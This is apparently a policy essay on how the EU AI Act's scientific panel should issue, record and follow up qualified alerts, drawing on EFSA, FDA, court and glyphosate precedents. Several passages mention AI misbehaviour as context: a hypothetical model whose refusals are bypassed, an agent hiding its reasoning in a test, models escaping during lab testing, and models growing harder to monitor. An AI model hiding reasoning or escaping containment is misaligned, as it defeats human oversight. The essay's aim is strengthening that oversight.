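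The study also found that fewer of the drugs recommended under the new method later left the market or received the FDA's strongest safety warning. This is weaker evidence because the comparison rests on a single change in 2007, when the FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules and Congress was pressing it over drug safety.

The two studies differ on the mechanism, but both support simultaneous voting, which takes almost no extra effort. However, *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined an FDA panel on heart devices between 1997 and 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when they voted simultaneously. This is the opposite of what simple herding would predict. The study covered only meetings with a split vote, so it couldn't detect herding that had produced unanimity, but it suggests that the seating plan can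 affect the outcome.

An AI panel could reduce these effects by asking each member, before the discussion, to write down the probability that the model is dangerous. The chair would then call on speakers in random order, and everyone would vote at the same time. Comparing the written estimates with the votes would also show how much the discussion had changed members' views.

### A dissent on bisphenol A

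Manufacturers have used the chemical bisphenol A in hard plastics and food can linings. In 2010 the Commission asked EFSA whether new research should change the tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. The limit was then 0.05 mg per kilogram of body weight. EFSA had taken the highest dose that seemed harmless to animals, 5 mg per kilogram, and divided it by 100 as a safety margin.

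The panel on food-contact materials kept the limit in September 2010. It noted that some studies of young animals had reported effects at lower doses, including changes in the brain and immune system and greater susceptibility to breast tumours. But those studies had many shortcomings, and the panel decided it couldn't yet judge what they meant for people.

One member, the nutrition researcher Catherine Leclercq, signed a minority opinion. She argued that the new findings raised uncertainties which the safety margin might not cover, so EFSA should call the limit temporary until better data arrived. She did not propose a lower limit or claim that the chemical was dangerous at ordinary levels. She and the rest of the panel had read the same studies and agreed that they were flawed, but they disagreed about whether flawed studies were enough reason to qualify a reassuring conclusion.

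A few months later the Commission banned bisphenol A from baby bottles as a precaution. In January 2015, after a fuller review, EFSA cut the limit to 4 micrograms (millionths of a gram) per kilogram. It called the new limit temporary, the label Leclercq had used, while it waited for a long-term American study in rats. Her opinion had put on record what the majority's limit depended on. The 2015 change doesn't show that the majority misread the evidence in 2010, because the later panel had more studies and better methods.

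The dissent was also well made because it disputed one feature of the conclusion and proposed a remedy that a regulator could understand without reading the studies. A dissent from an AI alert could be just as narrow. For example, a panel member might accept that a model can write working attacks but doubt that its safeguards fail as often as the rapporteur believes.

### When the bodies themselves disagree

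In April 2023 EFSA cut the limit again, to 0.2 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram, 20,000 times lower than the temporary 2015 limit. The table shows what each limit would allow a 70 kg adult.

| Limit | Per kilogram of body weight a day | For a 70 kg adult, a day |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, kept in 2010 | 50,000 nanograms | 3.5 milligrams |
| EFSA, 2015 (temporary) | 4,000 nanograms | 0.28 milligrams |
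| Germany's BfR, 2023 | 200 nanograms | 14 micrograms |
| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 nanograms | 14 nanograms |

EFSA based the new limit on an increase in the share of a certain type of immune cell in the spleens of mice exposed to bisphenol A. It argued that such an increase could lead to allergic lung inflammation or autoimmune disease. Most people in Europe were consuming more than the new limit, so EFSA concluded that bisphenol A in food was a health concern for all age groups.

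The European Medicines Agency and Germany's BfR both objected. The medicines agency did not accept that EFSA had shown a causal link between the change in immune cells and any illness. BfR also doubted that the change was harmful, criticised how EFSA had selected and weighed the studies, and calculated its own limit from the chemical's effect on sperm in rats. That limit was a thousand times higher than EFSA's but 20 times lower than the 2015 limit. The bodies agreed that the old limit was too high, and their dispute was over whether to count an early biological change as harm. An AI panel would face a similar choice if an agent hid its reasoning in a test but had not yet damaged anything.

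EFSA could not ignore the objections. Article 30 of its founding law, set out in the European Union's *Section 3 Operation* (2019), requires it to watch for differences between its opinions and those of bodies doing similar work. When it finds a potential difference, it must contact the other body, share the relevant information and identify the contentious points. If a substantive difference remains and the other body is an EU agency, a Commission scientific committee or a national authority, the two must resolve it or publish a joint document explaining the dispute and the uncertainties in the data. EFSA published one such document with the medicines agency and another with BfR.

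These documents didn't settle the dispute, and Article 30 sets no deadline and doesn't provide for anyone to resolve it. But readers could find each disputed point, with both positions, in one place. By contrast, the dispute over glyphosate reached the public mostly through open letters and rebuttals. IARC is neither an EU agency nor a national body, so Article 30 required EFSA to contact it and share information but not to produce a joint document.

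The European Commission's rules for the EU panel contain no similar duty. If the EU panel and the UN panel reached different conclusions about the same incident, nobody would have to explain why. Yoshua Bengio, who sits on both, could point out the difference in private, but a public explanation should not depend on the panels sharing a member. The two panels could agree to publish a joint note within a month of any serious disagreement. The EU panel would have to leave out providers' confidential data, so it might sometimes explain only that it had seen evidence the UN panel had not.

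### Thirty-one votes out of sixty

A qualified alert needs a majority of all the EU panel's members, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The case for letting so many people vote goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority is more reliable than any single voter if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and they err independently.

Suppose that each member is right 60% of the time, whether the model is dangerous or safe, that all 60 vote, and that one member's mistakes have no connection with another's. The chance that exactly k members vote for an alert on a dangerous model is

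C(60, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(60 − k)

where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 60. Adding the results for every k from 31 to 60 gives about 0.93. The panel would expect 36 votes for the alert, give or take about four, so it would usually clear 31. For a safe model, each member wrongly votes for an alert 40% of the time. Swapping 0.6 and 0.4 in the formula and adding the same terms gives about 0.04. Members who are only slightly better than a coin toss would together catch 93% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm on 4% of safe ones.

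Independence is the weak assumption. Members read the same reports, trained in the same field and listen to the same rapporteur, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if the votes are unrelated and 1 if they always match. A correlation of 0.1 sounds harmless. It means that any two members are both right 38.4% of the time, compared with 36% if they were independent. But 60 people form 1,770 pairs, and the small overlaps add up. The number of independent voters who would give an equally reliable average is

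60 / (1 + 59 × 0.1) = 60 / 6.9 ≈ 8.7

so the panel behaves like about nine voters. A majority of nine independent voters, each right 60% of the time, is right about 73% of the time. Misses would rise from 7% to 27% and false alarms from 4% to 27%. (The calculation matches the spread of the votes, not their exact pattern, so these figures are approximate.) Adding members barely helps, because at this correlation even a panel of thousands would be worth no more than ten independent voters.

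The correlation on the EU panel could easily be higher, since 57 of the 60 members have to rely on three colleagues' description of a provider's confidential documents. With a correlation of 0.3, the panel would be equivalent to about three independent voters and right about 65% of the time, hardly better than one member. The panel would gain more from having a second member write an independent critique of the draft than from ten more votes.

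Condorcet's result also implies that majority voting makes a panel less accurate than its individual members when each is more likely to be wrong than right. If a misleading test made each member right only 40% of the time, a full panel voting independently would catch 4% of dangerous models. The chair also has to put the right question to the vote. The law requires only "reason to suspect" that a model is dangerous. If members vote on whether it is probably dangerous, they will not flag many models that they would agree meet the legal standard.

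### Empty chairs and silent members

Absences have the same effect as recusals, because an alert still needs 31 votes. If 45 members vote, that is 69% of them. If members judge independently and are each right 60% of the time, the chance of catching a dangerous model falls from 93% to 14%.

A 30–15 vote for an alert would fail by one vote, yet under the same assumptions the model would have about a 90% chance of being dangerous if two models in a hundred are. Each vote for the alert multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. The margin of 15 votes therefore multiplies the odds by about 438, from 2 to 98 to roughly 9 to 1. A correlation of 0.1 would reduce the probability to about 6%, still above the 2% at which an inquiry was worth opening under the costs used earlier.

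Members can't solve the problem with proxies, because the regulation forbids them to delegate their responsibilities. But it requires the panel to adopt rules on voting "including through silence procedure". In a silence procedure, the secretariat sends out a draft with a deadline and treats anyone who doesn't reply as agreeing. EU law already provides for this in some committees of national officials. A member who neither objects nor abstains in time is treated as agreeing, although any member can stop the process by asking for a meeting.

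If the panel used a silence procedure for alerts, the 15 absent members would count as votes for an alert instead of against it. The alert would then need votes from only 16 of the 45 members who replied. The table compares the rules, again assuming that members are right 60% of the time and err independently.

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 vote, 31 needed | 93% | 4% |
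| 45 vote, 31 needed | 14% | Under 0.01% |
| 45 vote, silence counts as agreement | Over 99% | 78% |
| 45 vote, a majority of votes cast (23) needed | 91% | 9% |

Counting silence as consent to an alert would catch nearly every dangerous model, but it would also flag more than three-quarters of the safe ones, and the AI Office would soon stop taking the alerts seriously. The rule would also be easy to challenge in court, because the regulation requires "a decision by at least a simple majority of the members", and a provider's lawyers would argue that a member who never opened the email had not made a decision.

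The panel should keep the silence procedure for agendas and minutes. For alerts, EFSA's old written procedure is a better model. The secretariat sent members the draft, and EFSA adopted it only if a majority of all members explicitly approved it by the deadline. Otherwise, the draft went to the next meeting, or to a special one if the matter was urgent. The EU panel could hold its debate online, keep an electronic vote open for three days and hide the running total until voting closed. Members must already respond to requests from the chair and the secretariat, so the panel could fairly ask anyone who repeatedly failed to vote to resign.

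Of the rules in the table, a majority of votes cast comes closest to what a full panel would have achieved, but adopting it would require amending the regulation, as would the remedy for recusals.

### How AI reports record disagreement

The UN panel's first report, published in July 2026, deals with dissent in one line: "no member endorses every point". Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel had presented a smoothed consensus, although its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. They asked it to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority positions, and set out competing views with the basis for each.

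They are right about the line, which is true but nearly useless because it applies equally to every sentence in the report. A reader can't tell whether one member doubted a particular claim or 19 did. The panel has a practical excuse, since a report that covers the whole field makes hundreds of claims and has no room for 40 sets of comments. But the panel could still mark the dozen or so claims that members argued about most and give the number who disagreed with each.

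The UN panel's short briefs need this more than its annual reports do, because the briefs are the closest thing the panel has to an alert and, as Oweke notes, they go through less scientific scrutiny.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, does somewhat better. Its first full edition, in January 2025, drew on about a hundred experts, who acknowledged that they still disagreed on several questions, minor and major. It discussed the disagreements alongside the subjects they concerned. For example, it reported that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI within several years, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

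Readers of that passage learn what the positions are but not how many experts hold each one, since "some" could mean three or 40. They also can't tell who holds which view, so they can't check whether a view is linked to a particular employer or field. This is tolerable in a survey of a science but not in an alert about a named product, because the AI Office would need to know how many of the experts thought the company should face an inquiry.

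### Would published dissent weaken an alert?

The usual reason for keeping a panel's disagreements private is that a panel that appears united is harder to dismiss. If the EU panel votes 34 to 26 for an alert and publishes the result, the provider will mention the 26 dissenters in its first statement. The AI Office might also quote them when it closes a case it did not want to open.

The EU's Court of Justice provides a better argument for secrecy. It publishes no dissenting opinions and keeps its deliberations secret, partly to protect judges whose governments decide whether to renew their six-year terms. Members of the EU panel are more exposed to such pressure, since their terms last only two years and the Commission decides whether to renew them. If the panel published every vote by name, as the American committees do, a few members might vote to protect their chances of a future job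 at a provider.

But secrecy also causes problems. Sixty people can't reliably keep a close vote quiet, and a leaked split looks worse than a published one because it suggests the panel had something to hide. Members who lose a vote and have no official way to explain their dissent may go to a journalist, or say nothing even when they have spotted a real error. The confidentiality rules make this worse, because a member who goes public alone risks dismissal for revealing the panel's evidence.

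The size of a majority is also evidence. If the panel is equivalent to nine independent voters, a 7–2 result multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by about 7.6, while a 5–4 result multiplies them by only 1.5. Reporting both only as "the panel voted for an alert" leaves out most of the information in the vote. And if a panel always presents itself as united, readers can't tell when its members actually agree.

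A narrow dissent may even make an alert more useful. If 26 members accept the test results but doubt that the evaluator used the version of the model that customers get, the AI Office knows what to ask the provider first. The alert only opens an inquiry, so it doesn't have to settle the question. It is more reasonable to worry that dissent will weaken an urgent alert that may lead to a restriction, since the provider will use every doubt in court. But a court should hear those doubts, and it is better for the Commission to answer them before it acts than to discover them in the provider's appeal.

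The case for publication is therefore stronger, provided that the panel protects its members and keeps dissents short. It could publish the vote count for every alert but name only the members who choose to sign a minority opinion. The secretariat would keep the full voting record to check if someone later alleged a conflict of interest. EFSA's requirements would prevent most abuse, because dissenters would have to identify the passage they dispute and defend their objection in front of colleagues, and couldn't simply complain about the panel's general attitude. The rapporteur should add a brief reply, and the alert's summary should state the dissenters' main point so that a provider can't claim to have uncovered it.

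The panel could adopt all of this in its own rules of procedure if the secretariat agreed.

The panel should also record proposed alerts that fail. Minority opinions normally accompany a conclusion a panel has adopted, so if 30 members vote for an alert that needs 31, half the panel may suspect a danger without any record of it. The rules could require the secretariat to send the AI Office a confidential note whenever a failed alert received at least 20 votes, the number of members who can authorise a request for a provider's data. The note would give the count, the supporters' reasons and the evidence that might have changed the result. It wouldn't have the legal status of a qualified alert, but the Office can ask a provider questions without one. The panel should leave the provider's name out of anything it publishes about the vote, because the accusation lacked majority support.

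## From the alert to the authority's response

The EU panel can issue an alert once 31 of its members vote for it, but can't make anyone act on it. The AI Office and the rest of the European Commission decide whether to question the provider, test the model or take it off the market.

### An alert about Heron, day by day

Heron, the hypothetical model that fell below the Act's computing threshold, can illustrate the procedure. The example starts when an evaluator gets past the model's refusals in 40 of 50 attempts.

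On day 1, three panel members read the evaluator's report and start drafting an alert. The European Commission's Regulation 2025/454 lets members do this at any time on their own initiative. They finish the draft in two weeks, and the panel debates it online. Voting closes on day 18 with 34 members in favour, and the panel sends the alert the same day through a secure interface that the AI Office has to provide.

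The Office has two weeks to process a complete alert, so it should decide by day 32. On day 28 it asks for the transcripts of the evaluator's 50 attempts. Under the regulation, the alert then no longer counts as complete until the panel supplies them, which it does on day 38. Because the two weeks run from the receipt of a complete alert, the request seems to restart them and move the deadline to day 52. If the request only paused the two weeks, the Office would have four days left and the deadline would be day 42.

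The Office can ask for more information any number of times. A second request on day 52, answered in ten days, would move the deadline to day 76. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because officials shouldn't have to judge an alert on incomplete evidence, but it lets the Office keep extending its two-week deadline. The Office could fix this by publishing a list of what a complete alert contains and asking for anything else only once.

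It is also unclear who should answer the Office's questions about an alert. Article 19 tells the Office to ask "the requesting member". That phrase fits a request for data better, because such a request has a rapporteur, while an alert comes from the whole panel. The panel should name a contact in every alert and let that person supply facts without another vote.

On day 35, Heron's provider fixes the model's refusals, and after that few attackers can get working help from it. The interface must let the panel correct, modify or withdraw an alert, but the regulation doesn't specify whether a correction needs another 31 votes. The panel's rules could let the contact update a figure but require a vote to withdraw the alert or change its ground. If nobody updates the Heron alert, the Office will spend the last 17 days considering a risk that is mostly gone.

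On day 52 the Office either closes the alert or starts to act. Before it acts, it must inform the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

### What the Commission must do and what it may do

Under Article 90, the European Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, but it isn't required to. Recital 163 sounds firmer because it describes alerts as triggering follow-ups, but a recital can't create a duty that the article leaves out. The table lists the choices on day 52.

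| Response | What the Office or Commission must do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Close the alert | Decide within two weeks of having a complete alert | Whether to explain, publish anything or tell the Board |
| Request information | Inform the Board, and give the provider the legal basis, purpose and deadline | Whether to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand |
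| Evaluate the model | Consult the Board, and give the provider reasons for requesting access | Whether to use outside experts |
| Request measures | Before asking for risk-reducing measures, have an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern | Whether to accept the provider's own commitments instead |

The Office doesn't have to give reasons for closing an alert, although the same regulation requires them when it refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help or the panel's request for a provider's data. The Office must report regularly to the Board on data requests and inform it of measures, but closing an alert isn't a measure, so member states might never hear that the panel had warned about a model. The panel could cite the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions. The Office would probably answer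 that closing an alert changes nobody's legal position.

If the Office chooses to ask questions, the European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires providers to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. A provider that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. Sending a request would meet the two-week deadline, and no later step has a deadline, so an alert could get a prompt response but no result for a year.

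The Office could go further and evaluate Heron, but a gap in the rules would limit what it could investigate. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can evaluate a model for systemic risks only if it is already classified as a "model with systemic risk". Nobody has classified Heron, so for now the Office could evaluate it only to check the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, mostly about documentation and copyright, and only if the provider's documents had left questions open. Even a correct alert could therefore leave the Office without the power to investigate properly if it relied only on the risk ground in Article 90. The three members should use both grounds in that article, so that the Commission can classify Heron first and then test it.

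The duty to consult the Board might also delay an evaluation. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that the Board met on 18 November and expects to meet next in early March. If the Office consulted it only at meetings, an alert sent in December could wait three months to be evaluated. Article 92 doesn't require a meeting, so the Board could agree now to answer such consultations in writing within a few days.

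Once an evaluation begins, the European Commission can get much better access than outside evaluators usually do. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the model's weights, the systems that run it and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the testers were doing. OpenAI's embedded assessors have no comparable rights.

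The Commission can hire evaluators through an open call, but it can also appoint members of the EU panel directly. Appointing panel members saves time because they already know the evidence, but the Commission could end up paying someone to check a suspicion they had publicly supported. The regulation lets the provider object to an expert on grounds of independence. It also requires the Commission to consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but it doesn't mention an earlier vote on the same model. The Commission should let members who drafted the alert explain it to the evaluators but appoint other people to run the tests.

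After the evaluation, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Many cases would probably end in a settlement, because Article 93 allows the provider to offer commitments in a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Heron's provider might promise to keep attackers' success rate below one in 50 and pay for a monthly test. That would be a good result if the Commission checked the tests, but the panel has no right to comment on the offer. Article 19 gives the panel a limited role by providing for a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on measures. The secretariat appoints them in consultation with the panel's chair, and could choose three members who voted against the alert.

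### Stopping a model quickly

The steps above could take months, which is too long if a model is already helping people attack hospitals. Regulation 2026/1755 therefore allows interim measures. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, for example to health, the Commission can stop a provider from offering a model before opening formal proceedings.

However, it needs a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, and a model's being dangerous isn't in itself an infringement. The provider of a classified model must assess and reduce systemic risks, so serious danger would often suggest a breach. Heron's provider has no such duty until the Commission classifies the model. The Commission could instead use Article 93 to request a restriction, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate", but a request is slower to enforce if the provider refuses.

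A provider could also dispute the Commission's power to order a model off the market, which no court has ruled on. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. The provider might argue that such an order is more than a detail of procedure. The Commission would reply that proceedings are pointless if the damage happens first.

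In June 2026 a US directive took two Anthropic models offline. The Commission could not have issued a similar order then, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation on interim measures entered into force on 10 August. A government that can act by directive doesn't need to wait for 31 scientists, which is an advantage in an emergency. But outsiders can judge such an order only if the government publishes its evidence. An expert panel could help without delaying the order, by reviewing the evidence within a few weeks and publishing its view on whether the restriction should continue.

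### The panel depends on the office it alerts

An alert can embarrass the AI Office, since it may concern a danger the Office missed or a model it had decided not to investigate. Yet the Office is involved in most of the arrangements the panel needs to produce an alert.

The Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre run the secretariat, which manages members' conflicts of interest and monitors whether the panel follows its rules. The secretariat must also propose and agree to those rules. This gives the Office a veto over nearly every improvement the panel might want to make by itself, including minority opinions, expiry dates for alerts and a record of alerts that narrowly failed. The Commission also appoints the chair and decides who gets another term.

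Members are not paid for alerts they start themselves, which also discourages alerts. If an alert took three members ten working days each, they would do 30 days of unpaid work between them, while colleagues who helped the Office design a test would be paid. Most members have other jobs, so fewer would probably volunteer to draft alerts, even if their views about a model stayed the same.

None of this shows that the Office has interfered. It can't stop members from starting an alert or change the result of a vote, and several members are well-known critics of the companies it regulates. But when a panel's critics can't see its discussions, they look at its structure. If the panel issues no alert about a model that later causes harm, people will ask whether the Office wanted it to stay silent.

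### What the EU separated for food and joined for AI

The EU built EFSA to avoid this arrangement. Before 2002, committees inside the Commission advised on food safety, and the Commission also managed the beef market. In 1997 a European Parliament inquiry into BSE found that the Commission had put managing that market ahead of possible risks to human health. EFSA's founding law therefore distinguishes risk assessment, the scientific judgement of how dangerous something is, from risk management, the decision about what to do. EFSA does the first, and the Commission and member states do the second.

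| | EFSA's panels | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | EFSA's own staff | The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre |
| Chair | Chosen by the panel's members | Appointed by the Commission on the members' recommendation |
| Head office | A separate agency in Parma with its own director and budget | None outside the Commission |
| Publication | The law requires prompt publication of opinions, with any minority opinions | The law names opinions and recommendations, but not alerts |

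The separation lets scientists report an inconvenient danger without having to consider the cost of a ban, and it stops ministers from presenting a political choice as a scientific one. The separation is incomplete, because many of EFSA's questions come from the Commission, which also has seats on EFSA's Management Board.

There is a good case for keeping assessors close to regulators, though. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, the 1983 US National Research Council report that made the distinction famous, told agencies to keep the two tasks clearly apart in their documents. But it advised against giving them to separate organisations, because assessors who lose touch with regulators may answer questions that don't need answering.

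That argument applies with more force to AI. The Office holds the confidential documents, has the secure systems to share them, and is the only body that can compel a provider to answer questions. An agency in another city would take years to set up and would compete with the Office for the same few specialists. The panel's work this autumn also shows that a panel close to the Office can have influence quickly. Within about six weeks of a special meeting, its questions had gone into official requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, without an alert or a formal request for data. An EFSA panel would rarely influence an investigation that quickly.

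But informal influence leaves no record, so outsiders can't tell which questions came from the panel or whether the Office left any out. A panel that gets used to helping with the Office's inquiries may also find it harder to criticise the Office for not opening one.

The best compromise would be for the Office to keep briefing the panel and giving it access to data, while the Joint Research Centre alone handles alerts from the first draft to the vote. The Office would then first see an alert when it arrives. The Centre is also part of the Commission, so this would give only partial independence, but it wouldn't require a new agency. The Commission should also pay members for drafting any alert that at least 20 colleagues think worth finishing. This threshold would stop individuals from earning money from weak alerts. The change to pay would require amending the regulation, while the Office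 and the Centre could divide the secretariat's work between themselves.

### Who gets to read an alert

Article 12 of Regulation 2025/454 lists what the secretariat must publish, including members' names and declarations, the rules of procedure, the results of hearings, and "opinions or recommendations" that the panel provides as part of its tasks under Article 68(3) of the Act. The list doesn't mention qualified alerts.

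A campaigner could argue that the duty covers alerts anyway, because Article 68(3) lists alerting the Office among the panel's tasks and an alert contains an opinion. The Office could answer that the regulation deals with alerts in a separate chapter, with a secure interface, and elsewhere refers to tasks under Article 68(3) "and 90", which suggests that the two are different. Even if the campaigner won, the duty has exceptions for business secrets and for the EU's "strategic interests", which could cover much of an alert about a leading model.

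Anyone can also ask for an alert under the EU's general law on access to documents, but the Commission can refuse if publication would undermine an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The provider may also have trouble getting it, because in proceedings that could lead to a fine, Regulation 2026/1755 excludes the panel's internal documents from the provider's right to see the file. The provider does get a version of any document mentioned in the Commission's preliminary findings.

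It is sensible to keep an alert secret at first, because it may describe a working attack and the Office can learn more if the provider has no time to prepare. These reasons mostly no longer apply once the Office has decided what to do. The panel's rules should require a public summary of every alert when the Office closes it or takes its first measure, and in any case within 90 days. The summary would leave out trade secrets and instructions that could help an attacker. If publication would damage an investigation, the Office could ask for another 90 days, but only in writing.

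### Making the authority answer

In other fields, some bodies that can't enforce their warnings still have a right to a reply. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't regulate airlines or railways. When it sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary has 90 days to say in writing whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and must explain any refusal. The Board publishes both the recommendation and the reply.

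The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the financial system, can issue warnings and recommendations. Anyone who receives a recommendation must report what they have done or justify doing nothing, a rule known as "act or explain". Warnings create no such duty. The Board decides case by case whether to publish a warning or recommendation. The European Commission has a similar duty to explain itself on medicines. If it wants to depart from the European Medicines Agency's opinion on a new drug, it must attach a detailed explanation to its draft decision.

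British coroners have a weaker version of the American system. They can report a danger that might kill other people, and the recipient has 56 days to describe its plans or explain why it won't act. The law sets no penalty for failing to answer, and many recipients have missed the deadline. The American system works better partly because it publishes the letters from both sides, so a missing reply is easy to notice. Publication doesn't force anyone to agree, and transport officials have rejected some recommendations for decades. A duty to answer can also produce polite letters that contain no commitments.

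When the Office closes an alert, it should tell the EU panel which fact or argument it rejected and what new evidence would change its mind. One page would be enough, which even a small office can manage. If the Office thinks the panel was right but has more urgent work, it should say so, because the Commission and member states can solve a lack of staff. A public version of the answer could accompany the summary of the alert. Nothing in the regulation forbids the Office from starting now, but only an amendment would bind a future Office that didn't want to answer.

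### Enforcement in autumn 2026

The Commission's powers, which took effect on 2 August, cover more than dangerous models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the AI Office can now also investigate breaches of the Act's rules on prohibited practices. If each evaluation occupied six of the 36 staff in the AI Office's evaluation unit for three months, the unit could complete 24 a year only if its staff did no other work.

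The Office's response began in late August, when the Commission asked several AI companies how they reduce risks, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that the Act left Europe "well equipped" to deal with very capable models. She met the panel at its special meeting the same day. The Commission says participants discussed models that had escaped control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

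Others were less confident. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic and raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If it doesn't, a qualified alert about such an incident might not lead to any action, even if the panel's reasoning is sound.

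In November the Commission asked both companies for more details. According to Uuk, it asked the panel's questions about breaches of containment and also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The second topic matches one of the subjects of the October meeting, although this doesn't prove that the panel suggested the question. The same issue of the newsletter describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called for "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

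The Commission has not reported any qualified alert, and it mentioned none in its accounts of the Board's meeting on 18 November and the panel's meeting on 23 November. The panel may still have sent one, because an alert would go through a secure interface and no rule clearly requires anyone to announce it. The panel should at least be free to tell journalists who ask how many alerts it has sent.

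A lack of alerts also doesn't necessarily mean the panel has failed. The Office already knew about the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and could question both companies without an alert, so one would have added little. An alert is most useful when the Office doesn't know about a danger or doesn't want to act on it. Neither seems to have happened in public yet. The European Commission says it used the November meeting to brief members on work for which it needs scientific advice, and invited them to suggest other topics "for discussion with the AI Office". A panel that worked only on agreed topics would be a good advisory group, but it would do little to warn of dangers the Office had missed or didn't want to act on.

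### How courts test expert advice: titanium dioxide

If an alert leads to a restriction or a fine, the provider can challenge that decision in the EU's courts. Judges will examine how the Commission and its experts reached their conclusion, as a dispute over a white pigment shows, but they won't decide whether the model is dangerous.

The pigment titanium dioxide is used in paint, medicines and toys. In 2016 the French food and environmental safety agency proposed classifying it as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment supported a weaker label, "suspected" carcinogen, for certain fine powders. The European Commission adopted that label in 2019, and manufacturers and users of the pigment challenged it in court.

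The argument centred on a study in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling the dust. Inhaling too much of almost any dust can overwhelm a rat's lungs and cause tumours, so the committee had to estimate how full the lungs had become. It converted the weight of the dust into a volume using the density of single particles. But very small particles of titanium dioxide clump together, with gaps between them. If the clumps are half as dense as the particles, the same weight of dust fills twice the space. The lungs may therefore have been much fuller than the committee thought, and the tumours less relevant to people who inhale ordinary amounts.

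In November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification because it found that the Commission had made a manifest error in accepting the study as reliable. France and the Commission appealed. In *France v CWS Powder Coatings and Others* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself whether the density figure was appropriate, which was a scientific question. It still upheld the annulment, because the committee had not considered how clumping might affect its calculation and so had failed to take into account all the relevant factors.

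So experts may weigh a relevant factor differently from a judge, but they may not overlook it. This distinction is less clear than it sounds, because the judges had to accept some science about how dust behaves in a lung before they could decide that clumping was "relevant". A provider will also describe every disagreement as something the panel overlooked. The rule is still workable, since a court can check whether a report discusses a factor much more easily than it can check whether a density is correct.

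The judgment didn't show that titanium dioxide is safe. It also left open whether a substance has an "intrinsic" property of causing cancer if the harm depends on how much dust builds up. A similar argument could arise over a model that is dangerous only when users connect it to powerful tools.

Unlike D&A Pharma, which won its case because of an expert's ties, the pigment companies won because of a gap in the experts' reasoning. A court could therefore overturn a Commission decision even if the panel had no conflicts of interest. A full evaluation by the AI Office would offer some protection, but not if it repeated the panel's omission. The pigment companies also waited about five years for a final answer. Most AI models would be obsolete by then, so a provider might gain little from winning, and the Commission might learn of its mistake too late to help anyone.

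The panel can guard against this when it drafts the alert. The Heron alert should briefly list every serious doubt about the evidence, such as whether the evaluator tested the version that customers use, whether 50 attempts were enough and whether ordinary attackers could copy the method. Beside each one, the rapporteur should write how much weight the panel gave it and why. A court can accept a statement that the panel considered a doubt and gave it little weight, but the titanium dioxide committee had no such statement about clumping to show.

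## Keeping public trust when an alert is contested

A provider that objects to an alert can take its case to newspapers, legislators and the panel's funders without waiting for a court to rule. Monsanto did all three after IARC classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" in March 2015, and American officials were still attacking IARC's methods in 2026.

### Monsanto's plan

Monsanto planned its response to IARC's rating of glyphosate before the rating came out. In a February 2015 plan, the company assumed that IARC would rate glyphosate "possibly carcinogenic" and treated "probable" as less likely. *Spinning Science & Silencing Scientists* (2018), a report by Democratic minority staff of the House Science Committee, describes the plan and many internal emails, all obtained by people suing Monsanto. The staff wrote the report to rebut a hearing called by the committee's Republican chairman,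 so its commentary is partisan, but it quotes the documents directly.

The plan called for industry "outrage", social media posts about glyphosate's safety, and blogs and opinion articles by outside experts. Its channels included the trade group CropLife and the Genetic Literacy Project website.

Monsanto also tried to influence the scientific literature. In an email of 19 February 2015, its scientist William Heydens suggested saving money by having staff write parts of a review that outside scientists "would just edit & sign". A review of animal studies appeared the next month with the toxicologist Helmut Greim as lead author. David Saltmiras, a Monsanto employee, later recorded that he "ghost wrote" it. However, he was also a named author, so readers could see that Monsanto had taken part.

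After the verdict, Monsanto assembled an expert panel to dispute it. John Acquavella had worked on the project, but managers wanted to leave his name out because he was a former employee. Acquavella objected: "We call that ghost writing and it is unethical." The company then listed him.

A company is entitled to prepare for bad news and to argue that a panel is wrong. Hiding who wrote an argument is harder to defend, because readers can't take into account an interest they don't know about.

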